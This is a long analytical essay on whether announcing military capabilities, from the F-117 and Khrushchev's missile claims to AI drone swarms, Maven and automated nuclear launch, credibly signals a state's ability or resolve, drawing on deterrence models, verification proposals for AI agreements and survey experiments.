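Mahnken treats one apparent cost of announcing a weapon, that it may prompt a rival to arm faster, as one of the main reasons to announce it. In his "selective disclosure", a government reveals a capability to provoke a response, preferably one that is expensive and unproductive. His five criteria for choosing what to reveal follow from that aim: how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy will react, how quickly it could find a countermeasure, how much effort that would take, and how soon the revealing state could move on to something better.

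The F-117 and B-2 are Mahnken's leading cases. The Soviet Union had invested heavily in radar-based air defences, and stealth aircraft threatened to make much of that investment obsolete. The American press had reported on stealth research as early as 1975. In August 1980 Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, announced that the United States was developing a technology that "alters the military balance significantly." The F-117 entered service secretly in October 1983. In 1986 Caspar Weinberger, then secretary of defense, kept it out of an air raid on Libya to avoid revealing it. The Pentagon unveiled the aircraft on 10 November 1988 and displayed the first B-2 twelve days later.

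Mahnken (2021), in an article also called *Selective Disclosure*, presents the two unveilings as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on Moscow. There is evidence that stealth did so, as Mahnken reports that the Soviet Union raised its air-defence budget by 8 per cent a year after the F-117 entered service. But if the increases began soon after 1983, the 1988 unveiling can't have started them. They could have been a response to Brown's announcement, the press reports or what Soviet spies had learned.

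American politics also strongly influenced the timing of the announcements. Brown spoke during an election campaign, partly to answer criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1 bomber. The F-117 programme would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter's of playing politics with stealth, and it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the aircraft. These dates would have given a Soviet analyst little evidence of whether Washington would fight over Berlin.

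The announcements also did little military harm. US intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least another decade. The most damaging disclosure came in 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117 and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia. Weinberger's caution over Libya suggests that the secret still had some value to the Pentagon in 1986, but by 1988 the government apparently considered losing it acceptable.

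If a sender wants its rival to spend more on defence, the rival's reaction counts as a benefit and reduces the net cost of the signal. Whether extra spending by the rival helps the sender depends on which state can better afford the contest. Mahnken warns that a strategy that worked against the much smaller Soviet economy is unlikely to work against China unless each exchange strongly favours the United States. Provoking China could therefore be a real cost to Washington. Presumably, both an American government that hoped for stable relations and one that hoped to catch China unprepared would dislike that cost.

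China's practice is equally hard to interpret. Mahnken notes that China concealed new weapons for years to avoid provoking a united response, then moved towards displaying them, as in its parades of 2015 and 2019. The change could mean that Beijing had become more willing to use force, or that it had become strong enough to worry less about the response.

### Embarrassment

A public display can fail, as when the first three interceptors missed in a series of American missile-defence tests in 1983 and 1984. Mahnken reports that these failures made it harder for the Pentagon to present the system as reliable, and that officials worried the country's reputation for superior technology would suffer if the Soviet Union discovered they were exaggerating.

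A public test of a weapon can fail and embarrass the government that holds it. Because a reliable weapon is less likely to fail, a government's willingness to take this risk can be evidence that its weapon works. It is little evidence that the government would fight, since two governments with the same drones face the same chance of a crash in front of visitors, even if only one of them would go to war. A government can also avoid most of the risk by filming several trials and releasing only the best. To gain credibility from the risk, it would have to let outsiders watch a test whose result it did not know in advance.

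### How software changes the price

A state should conceal some of its military AI capabilities. An AI system that breaks into an enemy's networks through an unknown flaw may become useless once the enemy learns of the flaw. Long notes that the repair may take only a few changed lines of code and a software update. A government that revealed such a tool would risk losing a valuable capability, at least until it found another flaw.

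A drone swarm is different because a rival has to defeat physical machines as well as software. A rival that learns a swarm exists still needs enough jammers, guns or interceptors to stop it. The owner may also be able to update the software after a rival adapts, which fits Mahnken's fifth criterion. A state that has a better version almost ready loses little by showing the current one, so its willingness to disclose is better evidence of technical depth than of intent. Mahnken names autonomy as a field in which the United States might reveal that it is further ahead than others think, to make competitors spend money.

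AI may also make some disclosures riskier. *Dual Use Deception*, a study of arms-control agreements, finds that the more closely a technology is integrated into a state's armed forces and economy, the more the state risks exposing by sharing information about it. Disclosing a targeting system that draws on satellites, radars and command networks could reveal something about all of them. The risk is small if the state shows the public only an edited film, and greater if it lets foreign experts examine the system.

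Copying is easier when the underlying technology is already widely available. Anybody can download and run an open-weight AI model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis to calculate that the best such model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If announcing a capability built on a general-purpose model helped a rival match it in two months instead of three, the announcing state would lose one month of its lead. That loss could still be serious if the month fell during a crisis, or if the lead was growing quickly.

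Raschka compared only public models, however. Military systems also depend on secret data, specialised sensors and trained operators, which a rival cannot download, so the gap between two armies could be much longer than three months. But an announcement is least likely to reveal these parts of a system. A film of a swarm can show a rival what is possible, and the rival can start work with a downloaded model, while the sender keeps its training data and battle plans secret.

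### Recent displays

Three displays by the United States and China illustrate how the costs add up.

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the US deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The announcement was closer to a procurement pledge than a disclosure of what any system could do. In April 2024 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, disclosed that AI software had flown the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a human pilot. Frank Kendall, the secretary of the Air Force, rode in the aircraft the following month while the software flew it. In September 2025 China showed uncrewed aircraft, underwater vehicles and other robotic weapons at a Beijing parade marking 80 years since the end of the Second World War.

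| Display | Costs paid at the time | Costs that could come later |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Very little | Installment costs of buying the systems; tied-hands costs if the Pentagon missed its target |
| X-62A | Sunk costs from technical details given away and the small risk of a public failure | Almost none, since the Air Force made no promise about using the technology |
| Beijing parade | Sunk costs of staging it and of letting foreign analysts examine the hardware | Faster arming by China's neighbours and the United States |

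Replicator had the clearest potential to tie a government's hands, because anyone could count the systems when the deadline arrived. By August 2025 the Pentagon had fielded hundreds rather than thousands. Hicks, who had made the pledge, had left office that January with the rest of the Biden administration and was no longer there to answer for it. The United States did spend money on the drones, but a government that was not determined to fight China might also buy them as a precaution, because they would be useful if war came.

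The Air Force limited the risk of revealing the X-62A by announcing the dogfights months later, when it already knew they had gone safely, and by declining to say whether the software or the human pilot had won. Kendall's flight carried more risk, since reporters were there and an accident would have been humiliating, though safety pilots could take control. The flight showed his confidence in the software, but an Air Force secretary who opposed a war over Taiwan could have shown the same confidence.

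China's parade probably cost more than either American display, but Beijing would have spent much of that money anyway to mark the anniversary. The main drawbacks of including the uncrewed systems were that foreigners could learn from their size and shape, and that other countries may have bought more weapons in response. The parade also brought prestige at home and advertised Chinese arms to foreign buyers. Those benefits would appeal to a Chinese government whether or not it intended to use force.

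The most prominent American announcement of 2026 revealed even less. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI acceleration strategy that called for an "AI-first" force and set up seven fast-moving "pace-setting projects". Critics have dismissed it as display. As a signal to rivals, it has the same weakness as Replicator, because it describes what the Pentagon wants to build and leaves most of the cost to later budgets. It could become a costlier signal if Congress or the public punished officials for missing its goals. But they would be punished for slow progress with AI, which would not show whether the United States would fight.

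China's Atlas footage, released two months later, revealed more that rivals could use. The details of the launch vehicle might help Taiwan decide how many interceptors it needs. Taiwan would benefit most from those details if China attacked, so releasing them did Beijing the least harm if it never meant to attack.

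## Whether a rival can check the claim

The Atlas details would help Taiwan plan only if they were accurate. If a launch vehicle carries twice as many drones as CCTV reported, the footage would lead Taiwan to buy too few interceptors. And if China's army already has a better swarm it has not shown, Beijing gave up very little by showing this one.

The third premise of the case for announcements is that a rival can see that the claim is true and the cost is real. To be sure, the rival has to check that the capability exists, that the sender bore the cost of revealing it, and that the sender is not hiding something more important. The rival often can't check the cost without knowing what the sender is hiding.

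Suppose a government reveals a tool for breaking into military networks. It loses 50 by doing so if this was its best tool, and 5 if it has a better one in reserve. A resolved government gains 60 from influencing the rival and a bluffer gains 20, so a resolved government will reveal the tool in either case, while a bluffer will do so only if it has a better one. The rival initially thinks the government is as likely to be bluffing as resolved, and that half of all governments of each type have a better tool in reserve. Seeing the tool raises the rival's estimate that the government is resolved from one-half to two-thirds. If the rival could also confirm that the government had no better tool, it could be certain the government was resolved, because a bluffer without one would have lost 30 on balance.

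### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Over the next few years its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out long-range nuclear missiles in large numbers. A version of the missile had put Sputnik into orbit, but the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. Mahnken recounts that the Soviet air force had already exaggerated its bomber fleet at the 1955 Aviation Day parade, by flying its few M-4 Bisons in a way that made the fleet look much larger.

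For about four years, many Americans believed Soviet claims to be ahead in missiles. Kennedy promised to close the "missile gap" during his 1960 presidential campaign. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union, but not enough to settle the question. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and by September 1961 US intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. According to Mahnken, Kennedy then let Khrushchev know that Washington knew it was ahead. The bluff had a drawback for Moscow even while people believed it, because fear of the gap built support for a larger American missile force.

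Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, and it made Khrushchev's false claim about the number of Soviet missiles easier to believe. American reconnaissance satellites could expose that claim because the missiles needed large, fixed launch sites that analysts could find and count. But the photographs did not show how much risk Khrushchev would take with the few missiles he had, which Kennedy had to judge during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

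### The Homing Overlay Experiment

In the 1980s the United States planned a deception of its own involving the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four US Army missile-defence tests. The interceptors were supposed to destroy incoming nuclear warheads by colliding with them. The first three missed. On 10 June 1984 the fourth hit an unarmed warhead, launched on a missile from California, more than 100 nautical miles above the Pacific.

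In 1993 four former Reagan administration officials told the *New York Times* that the success was a fraud. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, they said the Pentagon had rigged the fourth test and faked other data to mislead Moscow, and had misled Congress as well. They also said the deception helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response.

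Congress asked its audit agency, GAO, to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet views of American missile defences. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the equipment stayed on the target but did not interfere with the interceptor. According to GAO, the fourth test was genuine. The interceptor found the target with its own infrared sensor rather than by following a beacon, and the collision destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge.

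However, the Pentagon had made the target easier for that sensor to see. GAO considered this reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work, but the Pentagon had not told Congress about the change or the deception plan. Congress took ten years to get a full account, even though it paid for the tests and could demand the records. A foreign government would have been much less likely to learn that the target was unusually visible. A genuine test under easy conditions could therefore have misled Moscow about as much as a faked one.

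Moscow's beliefs are harder to establish. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, defended the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the wider missile-defence programme that Reagan announced in 1983. The Independent reported that, according to McFarlane, a former Soviet legislator, Vladimir Lukin, had told him, "You accelerated our catastrophe by about five years." The remark is second-hand, from a man with a policy to defend, and it concerns the effects of American policy rather than whether anyone in Moscow trusted the tests.

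According to Soviet documents cited in Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, a commission of scientists, officers and industry officials concluded soon after Reagan announced SDI that the United States was unlikely to deploy even prototype lasers and similar weapons before about 2000. Soviet leaders nevertheless approved two large research programmes in July 1985. Most of the projects in them had begun earlier, and the leaders did not commit to deploying anything. Podvig attributes much of the push to the Soviet defence industry, which used SDI to promote work it already wanted to do. The spending is therefore weak evidence that Soviet leaders believed American claims.

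None of this establishes how Soviet analysts interpreted the June 1984 interception, which involved a collision and not a laser. Moscow could react quickly to a test. It approved Kontakt, an aircraft-launched anti-satellite rocket, two weeks after the second American test of a similar weapon in 1984. But it was responding to what the United States might soon be able to do, and that did not require a view of American intentions.

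### Why AI is harder to check

Arms inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, and experts on both sides could check the readings against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI, because the methods researchers use to study what happens inside AI models do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

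Two drones that look the same can run different software, and their owner can change the software after an inspector has left. Footage of a successful trial is weak evidence of how often the system works. A swarm that hits the right vehicle in 30 per cent of trials has a 97 per cent chance of at least one hit in ten attempts. If the owner films ten trials and releases only a successful one, a foreign analyst can hardly tell that swarm from one that succeeds nine times out of ten.

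It is also difficult to tell which AI systems are military at all. Hickey follows a foundation model through four stages of its life and finds that civilian and military work can look alike at every one:

| Stage | Civilian purpose | Military purpose that could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as computing power | Modelling the climate | Simulating military plans |
| What the trained model can do | Helping doctors with diagnoses | Sorting casualties on a battlefield |
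| The system built around the model | Planning commercial deliveries | Planning military supplies |
| Deployment | Selling access to companies | Supplying a defence ministry |

Hickey considers computing power the most promising input for telling the two apart. Foundation models might also help intelligence analysts sort through large amounts of data, but they make false information easier to produce, and Hickey leaves open which effect will be greater.

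Even a rival that knows how much computing power a developer has can misjudge the developer's capabilities, because the developer may get more out of its chips than outsiders expect. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost considerably less to develop, and needed much less infrastructure, than leading American models. Its developers attributed this partly to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them.

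An intelligence agency that counted chips to judge the ability of a developer like DeepSeek would underestimate it. If the agency used the quality of the developer's models to estimate its spending, it would guess too high and could wrongly credit a government with a sacrifice.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a prominent proposal for keeping the peace, depends on rivals being able to watch each other's progress in AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. A state that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would sabotage a project that threatened to give one state such a lead, first covertly, then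 with open cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage states from trying.

To know when to act, a state has to see what its rivals are doing. The proposal relies on espionage to begin with, and on inspections that a state could demand by threatening sabotage. It also describes a possibility, which it acknowledges is speculative, that AI systems might one day carry out inspections without giving away secrets.

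The AI Frontiers essay argues that states would often misjudge what their rivals are doing. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. Progress could come faster than spies can report it, and the work could be spread across several companies and many sites. Spying could also increase tension, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may steal the means of catching up.

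Under such a regime, a state close to a breakthrough would be tempted to understate its progress, the opposite of Khrushchev's deception, because admitting the truth would invite an attack. Rivals therefore could not take silence as reassurance. A state that announced its progress anyway would run a real risk of attack, but rivals might conclude that it had already protected its data centres and had little to fear.

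*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds the argument circular. States are supposed to win inspections by threatening to sabotage a rival that crosses a red line, but without inspections they cannot tell whether it has crossed one. Even developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and a model can improve considerably after its main training. A rival could also advance in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts red lines for AI with the one in nuclear deterrence, a nuclear attack, which everyone can recognise.

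Hendrycks, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal, and Khoja respond to its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but argue that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They propose a red line at AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. They say most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which is long enough for a rival to notice and respond. The largest data centres are hard to hide, and security at most AI companies is lax. They add that a red line can be vague and still work, since no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack even though Washington has never specified exactly how it would respond.

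The reply works against anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would make the problem go away, but it is less convincing on whether states could see enough to make MAIM work. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed, whereas a rival could automate its research inside a data centre that looked the same as before. Satellites can find the building but can't show what its chips are doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a state which protects its project and refuses inspection, even after limited sabotage, will have given "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. This behaviour fails the separating condition, because a state with no wish to dominate anybody would also have good reason to protect its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves expect intelligence agencies to spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology even when little is at stake. Refusing inspection might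 make a rival think aggression more likely, but it would not prove it.

MIRI would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are more like Khrushchev's launch sites, because outsiders can find and count them. But a limit would also delay civilian uses of AI. DeepSeek's success suggests that states would also have to keep lowering any limit on computing power as algorithms improved.

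### What outside checks could confirm

A government could make its claims more believable by letting an outsider test the system, as AI companies do when they give the UK government's AI Security Institute access to their models. An outside tester can choose the tasks, report failures as well as successes, and disclose any conditions that made the job easier. The Pentagon failed to disclose such conditions when it told Congress about the 1984 interception.

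Such a test would be much better evidence of ability than a film edited by the developer. But it would not show how the system would do against an enemy who behaved differently from the one in the test, whether the developer had a stronger system it did not submit, or whether anyone gave up an advantage by taking part.

A Chinese official might also doubt a test result from the government of a close American ally. The problem would be worse for a military system, because an army would rarely let a foreign institute choose the targets and publish the failures. If the army allowed only a friendly tester, its rival would have to trust both the army and the tester.

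Combat is a test that the sender cannot fully control. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sensors and helps the US military identify targets. Before 2026, an American unit had used it with twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the American and Israeli war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped them attack thousands of targets in a short time.

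An outsider can count strikes and see what they hit, so the war with Iran is better evidence of what Maven can do than a peacetime exercise would be. But the outsider cannot tell how many of those strikes the same force would have managed without Maven, or how Maven would perform against China, which is far better able to attack American networks and sensors. The war also showed that Washington was willing to fight Iran, but not what it would do over Taiwan, since software that finds targets is as useful for defending an ally as for starting a war.

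Outsiders can even misread how people use a system in combat. Early reports suggested that Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, generated targets that human operators had only seconds to approve. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected rules set by human commanders. Rivals may not be able to tell from the results of strikes whether a person or a program decides to fire.

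Combat can expose physical weapons more thoroughly, because an enemy may recover the wreckage. Mahnken cites Russian press reports that Russia's armed forces obtained two American Tomahawk cruise missiles fired in Syria and planned to use them to improve their electronic defences. An enemy might recover a drone in the same way, along with any software on board, but is much less likely to capture a system like Maven, which can run on computers far from the fighting.

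Formal verification would go further than either tests or combat by giving rivals regular access under an agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent methods for checking large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. Using several methods at once would make cheating harder, because a state would have to defeat all of them. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) points out that states may be unwilling to sign an agreement unless they can check that others are keeping it.

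If the methods worked, inspectors could confirm that the monitored chips had followed an agreed rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs. They would also need a reliable count of the state's chips to rule out a secret project elsewhere. Baker and colleagues describe methods for work that uses thousands of advanced chips, but adapting an existing model to steer drones may take far fewer. Inspectors might therefore establish that China had kept to a limit on its largest models without learning how well the Atlas swarm works or whether China has hidden a better one.

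## Announcements meant to show resolve

The fourth premise of the case for announcements is that they reveal intention as well as ability. Threats make this premise hard to test, because a better weapon can make a threat more believable without revealing anything about intention. If China let foreign experts test the Atlas swarm freely, and they found that it worked as well as CCTV reported, Taiwan's government would have good reason to take Chinese threats more seriously. But it would not have learned whether Beijing cared more about the island than Taiwan had thought.

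### How a better weapon changes a threat

Suppose the disputed island is again worth 10 to a resolved state and 4 to a bluffer, a war would cost either type 3, and each has an even chance of winning. A resolved state expects to gain 5 on average by fighting, more than the war would cost, so it would fight. A bluffer expects to gain only 2, so it would not. The state then unveils a drone swarm that raises its chance of winning to 80 per cent. A bluffer now expects to gain 3.2, so it would fight too. The rival should believe the threat from either type, but it still doesn't know which type it faces.

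The two types could act differently later. If the war turned out to cost 4, the state that valued the island at 4 would want to stop, while the one that valued it at 10 would keep fighting. If the rival learned to jam the swarm and the odds went back to even, a threat from the state that valued the island at 4 would be a bluff again.

Buying the swarm in advance is also a reducible cost. If the state would otherwise have spent 1 on weapons once the war began, the war now costs it only 2 more, which makes its threat even more believable. But both types recover the same amount, so the purchase doesn't help a rival tell them apart. Slantchev cites a 2003 study by Rector, who treated mobilisation purely as early payment for a war and concluded that it had no value as a signal.

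Slantchev thinks this conclusion leaves out how mobilisation changes the odds of winning. He compares a state's payoff from backing down with its payoff from fighting. A leader who makes a public promise lowers the first, and one who mobilises troops raises the second. The state is committed to fight once fighting has the higher payoff. In earlier models of deterrence, a state either had such a commitment or lacked one, and the question was how it could convince others. In Slantchev's model, a state can create a commitment that it did not have before.

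One of his examples shows this in a case where neither side has private information. A state holds territory that it values at 0.6, and it would lose 0.2 by fighting, on top of whatever it spends on its forces. Its challenger values the territory at 0.5 and would lose only 0.01 by fighting. At first the holder would rather give up the territory than fight, because its best payoff from war is −0.02 and giving up would leave it with 0. It nevertheless spends 0.37 on its forces. Giving up would then leave it with −0.37 and fighting with about −0.05, so it would fight. The challenger knows this and leaves it alone. The challenger learned nothing about the holder's resolve, since it knew the holder's values from the start.

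The method is less safe when the holder doesn't know how much the challenger wants the territory. The holder then spends 0.25, which is too little to deter this challenger but enough to make forcing a surrender more expensive than the challenger thinks worthwhile. A believable threat prevents war only if the other side would rather give way than fight. Here neither side would, so the two states go to war even though each knows that the other's threat is real.

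Mobilisation can also reveal something about resolve. In another of Slantchev's examples, where the challenger's costs of fighting are higher, the defender initially thinks there is a 58 per cent chance that the challenger would fight. That rises to 87 per cent when the challenger mobilises, because challengers that care little about the territory aren't willing to pay for mobilisation. The defender then gives way, despite the 13 per cent chance that the challenger is bluffing. But the defender learns about the challenger's resolve only because the challenger has to pay to mobilise during the crisis, and a government that merely unveils a swarm it already owns does not have that expense.

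Silence does not prove weak resolve either. In a separate model by Slantchev, a strong state may feign weakness during a crisis to keep the advantage of surprise.

### Whether cheap fighting shows weak resolve

Drones and other uncrewed weapons also reduce what a government sacrifices by fighting, which some scholars think makes its threats less convincing. In her 2016 book *Cheap Threats*, the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain argued that the United States had damaged its credibility in this way by relying, since late in the Cold War, on volunteers, contractors, drones and precision bombing, and by borrowing rather than raising taxes to pay for its wars. In her view, when a government gives up so little to use force, threatening force doesn't show that it badly wants to win. By her count, American threats meant to change an opponent's behaviour succeeded 55 per cent of the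 time during the Cold War but only 25 per cent afterwards.

The figures provide little support for the argument. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, a review of the book, Sechser points out that the figures rest on 19 cases and that the difference is not statistically significant. Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes. One is a nuclear threat that the United States supposedly made to China in 1953 through India's prime minister, who denied passing it on. Counting the three as failures cuts the Cold War success rate to 27 per cent, almost the same as the later rate.

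Sechser also asks why an enemy would doubt that a state will use force if doing so requires so little sacrifice. He answers that the sacrifice was never small enough to remove that doubt. Long ground wars still required a great deal of it, and an enemy could see that Washington was avoiding them. In 2011 President Obama revealed the limits of American resolve to Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, when he said publicly that he would not send ground troops there. On this account, a state that relies on machines reveals something about its intentions that it would prefer to hide.

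Zegart (2014), in *Deterrence in the Drone Age*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. She argued that sending ground troops shows a willingness to start a fight but not to sustain one, because voters may turn against a war that kills many of their soldiers. A government can keep flying drones for years without losing a pilot. Drones are also much cheaper. A Reaper cost about $12 million at the time, roughly a tenth of the price of an F-22 fighter, and keeping one American service member in Afghanistan cost about $2.1 million a year.

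Zegart later tested her argument by surveying 259 foreign military officers. The survey took place between 2015 and 2017, while the officers were studying at the US National Defense University and Naval War College, according to Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds*. The resulting article, *Cheap fights, credible threats*, concludes that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones can show resolve in new ways.

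Experienced officers are a better group to ask than students, but those whose governments send them to American colleges may not think like officers in Beijing or Moscow. The survey also measured opinions rather than how any government had responded to a threat. Zegart studied future drones that would resemble uncrewed fighter jets, in disputes where only the state making the threat has armed drones. The United States and China both have armed drones, so her findings don't directly apply to a crisis between the two.

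Even where Zegart is right, drones may make a threat believable without revealing hidden resolve. If they reduce the expected losses from a war over the disputed island from 3 to 1, a bluffer with an even chance of winning would fight, because its expected gain of 2 now exceeds its losses. The threat is more credible because carrying it out now takes less resolve. This applies only to threats that drones can carry out. China could convincingly threaten to send drones over Taiwan every week, but occupying Taiwan would still take soldiers, and a film of a drone swarm doesn't show how many soldiers Beijing would be willing to lose.

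### Revealing a secret weapon in a crisis

A government may keep a weapon secret in peacetime and reveal it when a dispute becomes dangerous. CSIS built a formal model of this decision, in which an aggressor and a defender each try to learn about the other's forces, resolve and intentions. Its report identifies three situations in which a government gains by revealing the weapon.

| Purpose of revealing | When it pays | CSIS's example |
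|---|---|---|
| To substitute for force | The state is much stronger than its rival, which has underestimated it | China unveils a weapon in a standoff with the Philippines instead of making a more confrontational show of force |
| To reduce risk | The two sides are about equally strong, and the rival is taking a dangerous gamble | The United States unveils a weapon during a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan instead of sending carriers and bombers |
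| To compensate for weakness | A war elsewhere has lowered the rival's opinion of the state's forces | Russia shows off new weapons after performing badly in Ukraine |

The crises over Taiwan and the Philippines are hypothetical. The war in Ukraine is real, but CSIS used it in 2024 to predict that Russia would show off new capabilities more than the United States would, and did not trace the effect of a particular disclosure. CSIS relied on a model partly because states hide and exaggerate their strength, which makes the historical record unreliable. That is a fair reason, but the three cases remain predictions for historians to test. The report describes the model in words rather than equations, so readers cannot check how much its results depend on particular assumptions.

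In all three situations, the weapon works by changing the rival's estimate of who would win. It does not show the rival how much the other side cares about the dispute, and might even suggest that the other side cares less than the rival had feared. CSIS sees an advantage in revealing a weapon in a dispute over Taiwan because Washington could then send a smaller force. By Sechser's reasoning, Beijing could take this as a sign that Washington did not want to risk its ships.

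Domestic politics also complicates the advice for reducing risk. CSIS suggests that economic decline or a power struggle in Beijing might lead Chinese leaders to gamble on a quarantine. A leader who expected to lose office by backing down might go ahead even after learning that the military odds were worse. The new weapon would deter that leader only if losing a war seemed more dangerous than retreating.

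### Handing the decision to a machine

A government could try to make its threat believable by giving up the power to back down. Schelling explained the idea with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel will probably win, because the other driver can no longer hope that the first one will swerve.

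Launching a nuclear weapon at a country that can strike back would be disastrous, so an enemy may doubt that any sane leader would do it over a limited dispute. But a leader can take steps that might lead to war without anyone choosing it. Schelling compared this to two mountaineers roped together. Neither would believe a threat by the other to jump, but one who moves closer to the edge raises the risk of a slip that would kill them both, and the other may give in to end that risk.

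Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, apply this logic to automated nuclear launch. Leaders can also tie their hands or raise the risk of war by making public threats, putting missiles on high alert or letting junior officers launch them. In each of these cases, barring a malfunction, a person still has to decide to fire. An automated system removes more of that choice, because a computer doesn't factor in how terrible a war would be unless someone has programmed it to.

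Such a system could make a threat almost completely believable without revealing whether its owner was resolute. If the rival was certain to back down, a bluffer would also switch the system on, because the bluffer would expect never to suffer the consequences.

The risk of an accident could separate the two types. Suppose either would lose 1,000 from a mistaken launch. If the chance of a mistake during the crisis is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1, and both types would accept it to gain the island. If the chance is 1 in 200, the expected loss is 5, which only the resolved state would accept. The system is therefore evidence of resolve only if its owner believes it is dangerous, and a rival would have to know what the owner believes.

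The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automated system, during the Cold War. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the country's leaders, it was designed to treat them as dead and pass the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker, who would still have made the final decision.

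Moscow kept Perimeter secret, so it could not deter American leaders who did not know it existed. Green and Long illustrate the problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if the country is attacked, but has not yet told the world. When the Soviet ambassador reveals the machine, an American general dismisses it as a trick. American leaders might also have disbelieved Moscow if it had offered only an announcement of Perimeter. The secret system could still have been useful to Soviet leaders, because if they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they had less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning.

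Even a well-publicised Perimeter would have threatened only retaliation for a nuclear attack, and most governments would have expected that retaliation anyway. A nuclear threat is much harder to make believable when its purpose is to conquer a neighbour.

### Experiments with the British public and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could help with a threat of that kind. They ran three survey experiments about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All respondents first read that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. This warning did not mention nuclear weapons.

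Respondents then read a version in which Putin threatened to respond to any such attack by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries. In the ordinary version, people kept control of the launch. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied Putin, and whether the UK should help defy him.

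The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied it, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. Support for using missiles and aircraft fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation strengthened the threat further. On average, respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer controlled the launch than when Putin did. The share strongly opposed to defying Putin was 20 per cent with automation and 10.9 per cent without it.

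The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because it stressed that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, whereas a real system might let someone override the computer. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that language for the second experiment, which they ran in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public. Automation again made nuclear use seem more likely, but this time it had no statistically significant effect on willingness to defy the threat.

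The third experiment used the milder wording with 117 members of the UK Parliament in October 2024. Each MP read the vague warning and then both nuclear threats in random order.

| MPs' average answers | Vague warning | Ordinary nuclear threat | Automated nuclear threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO defies it | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
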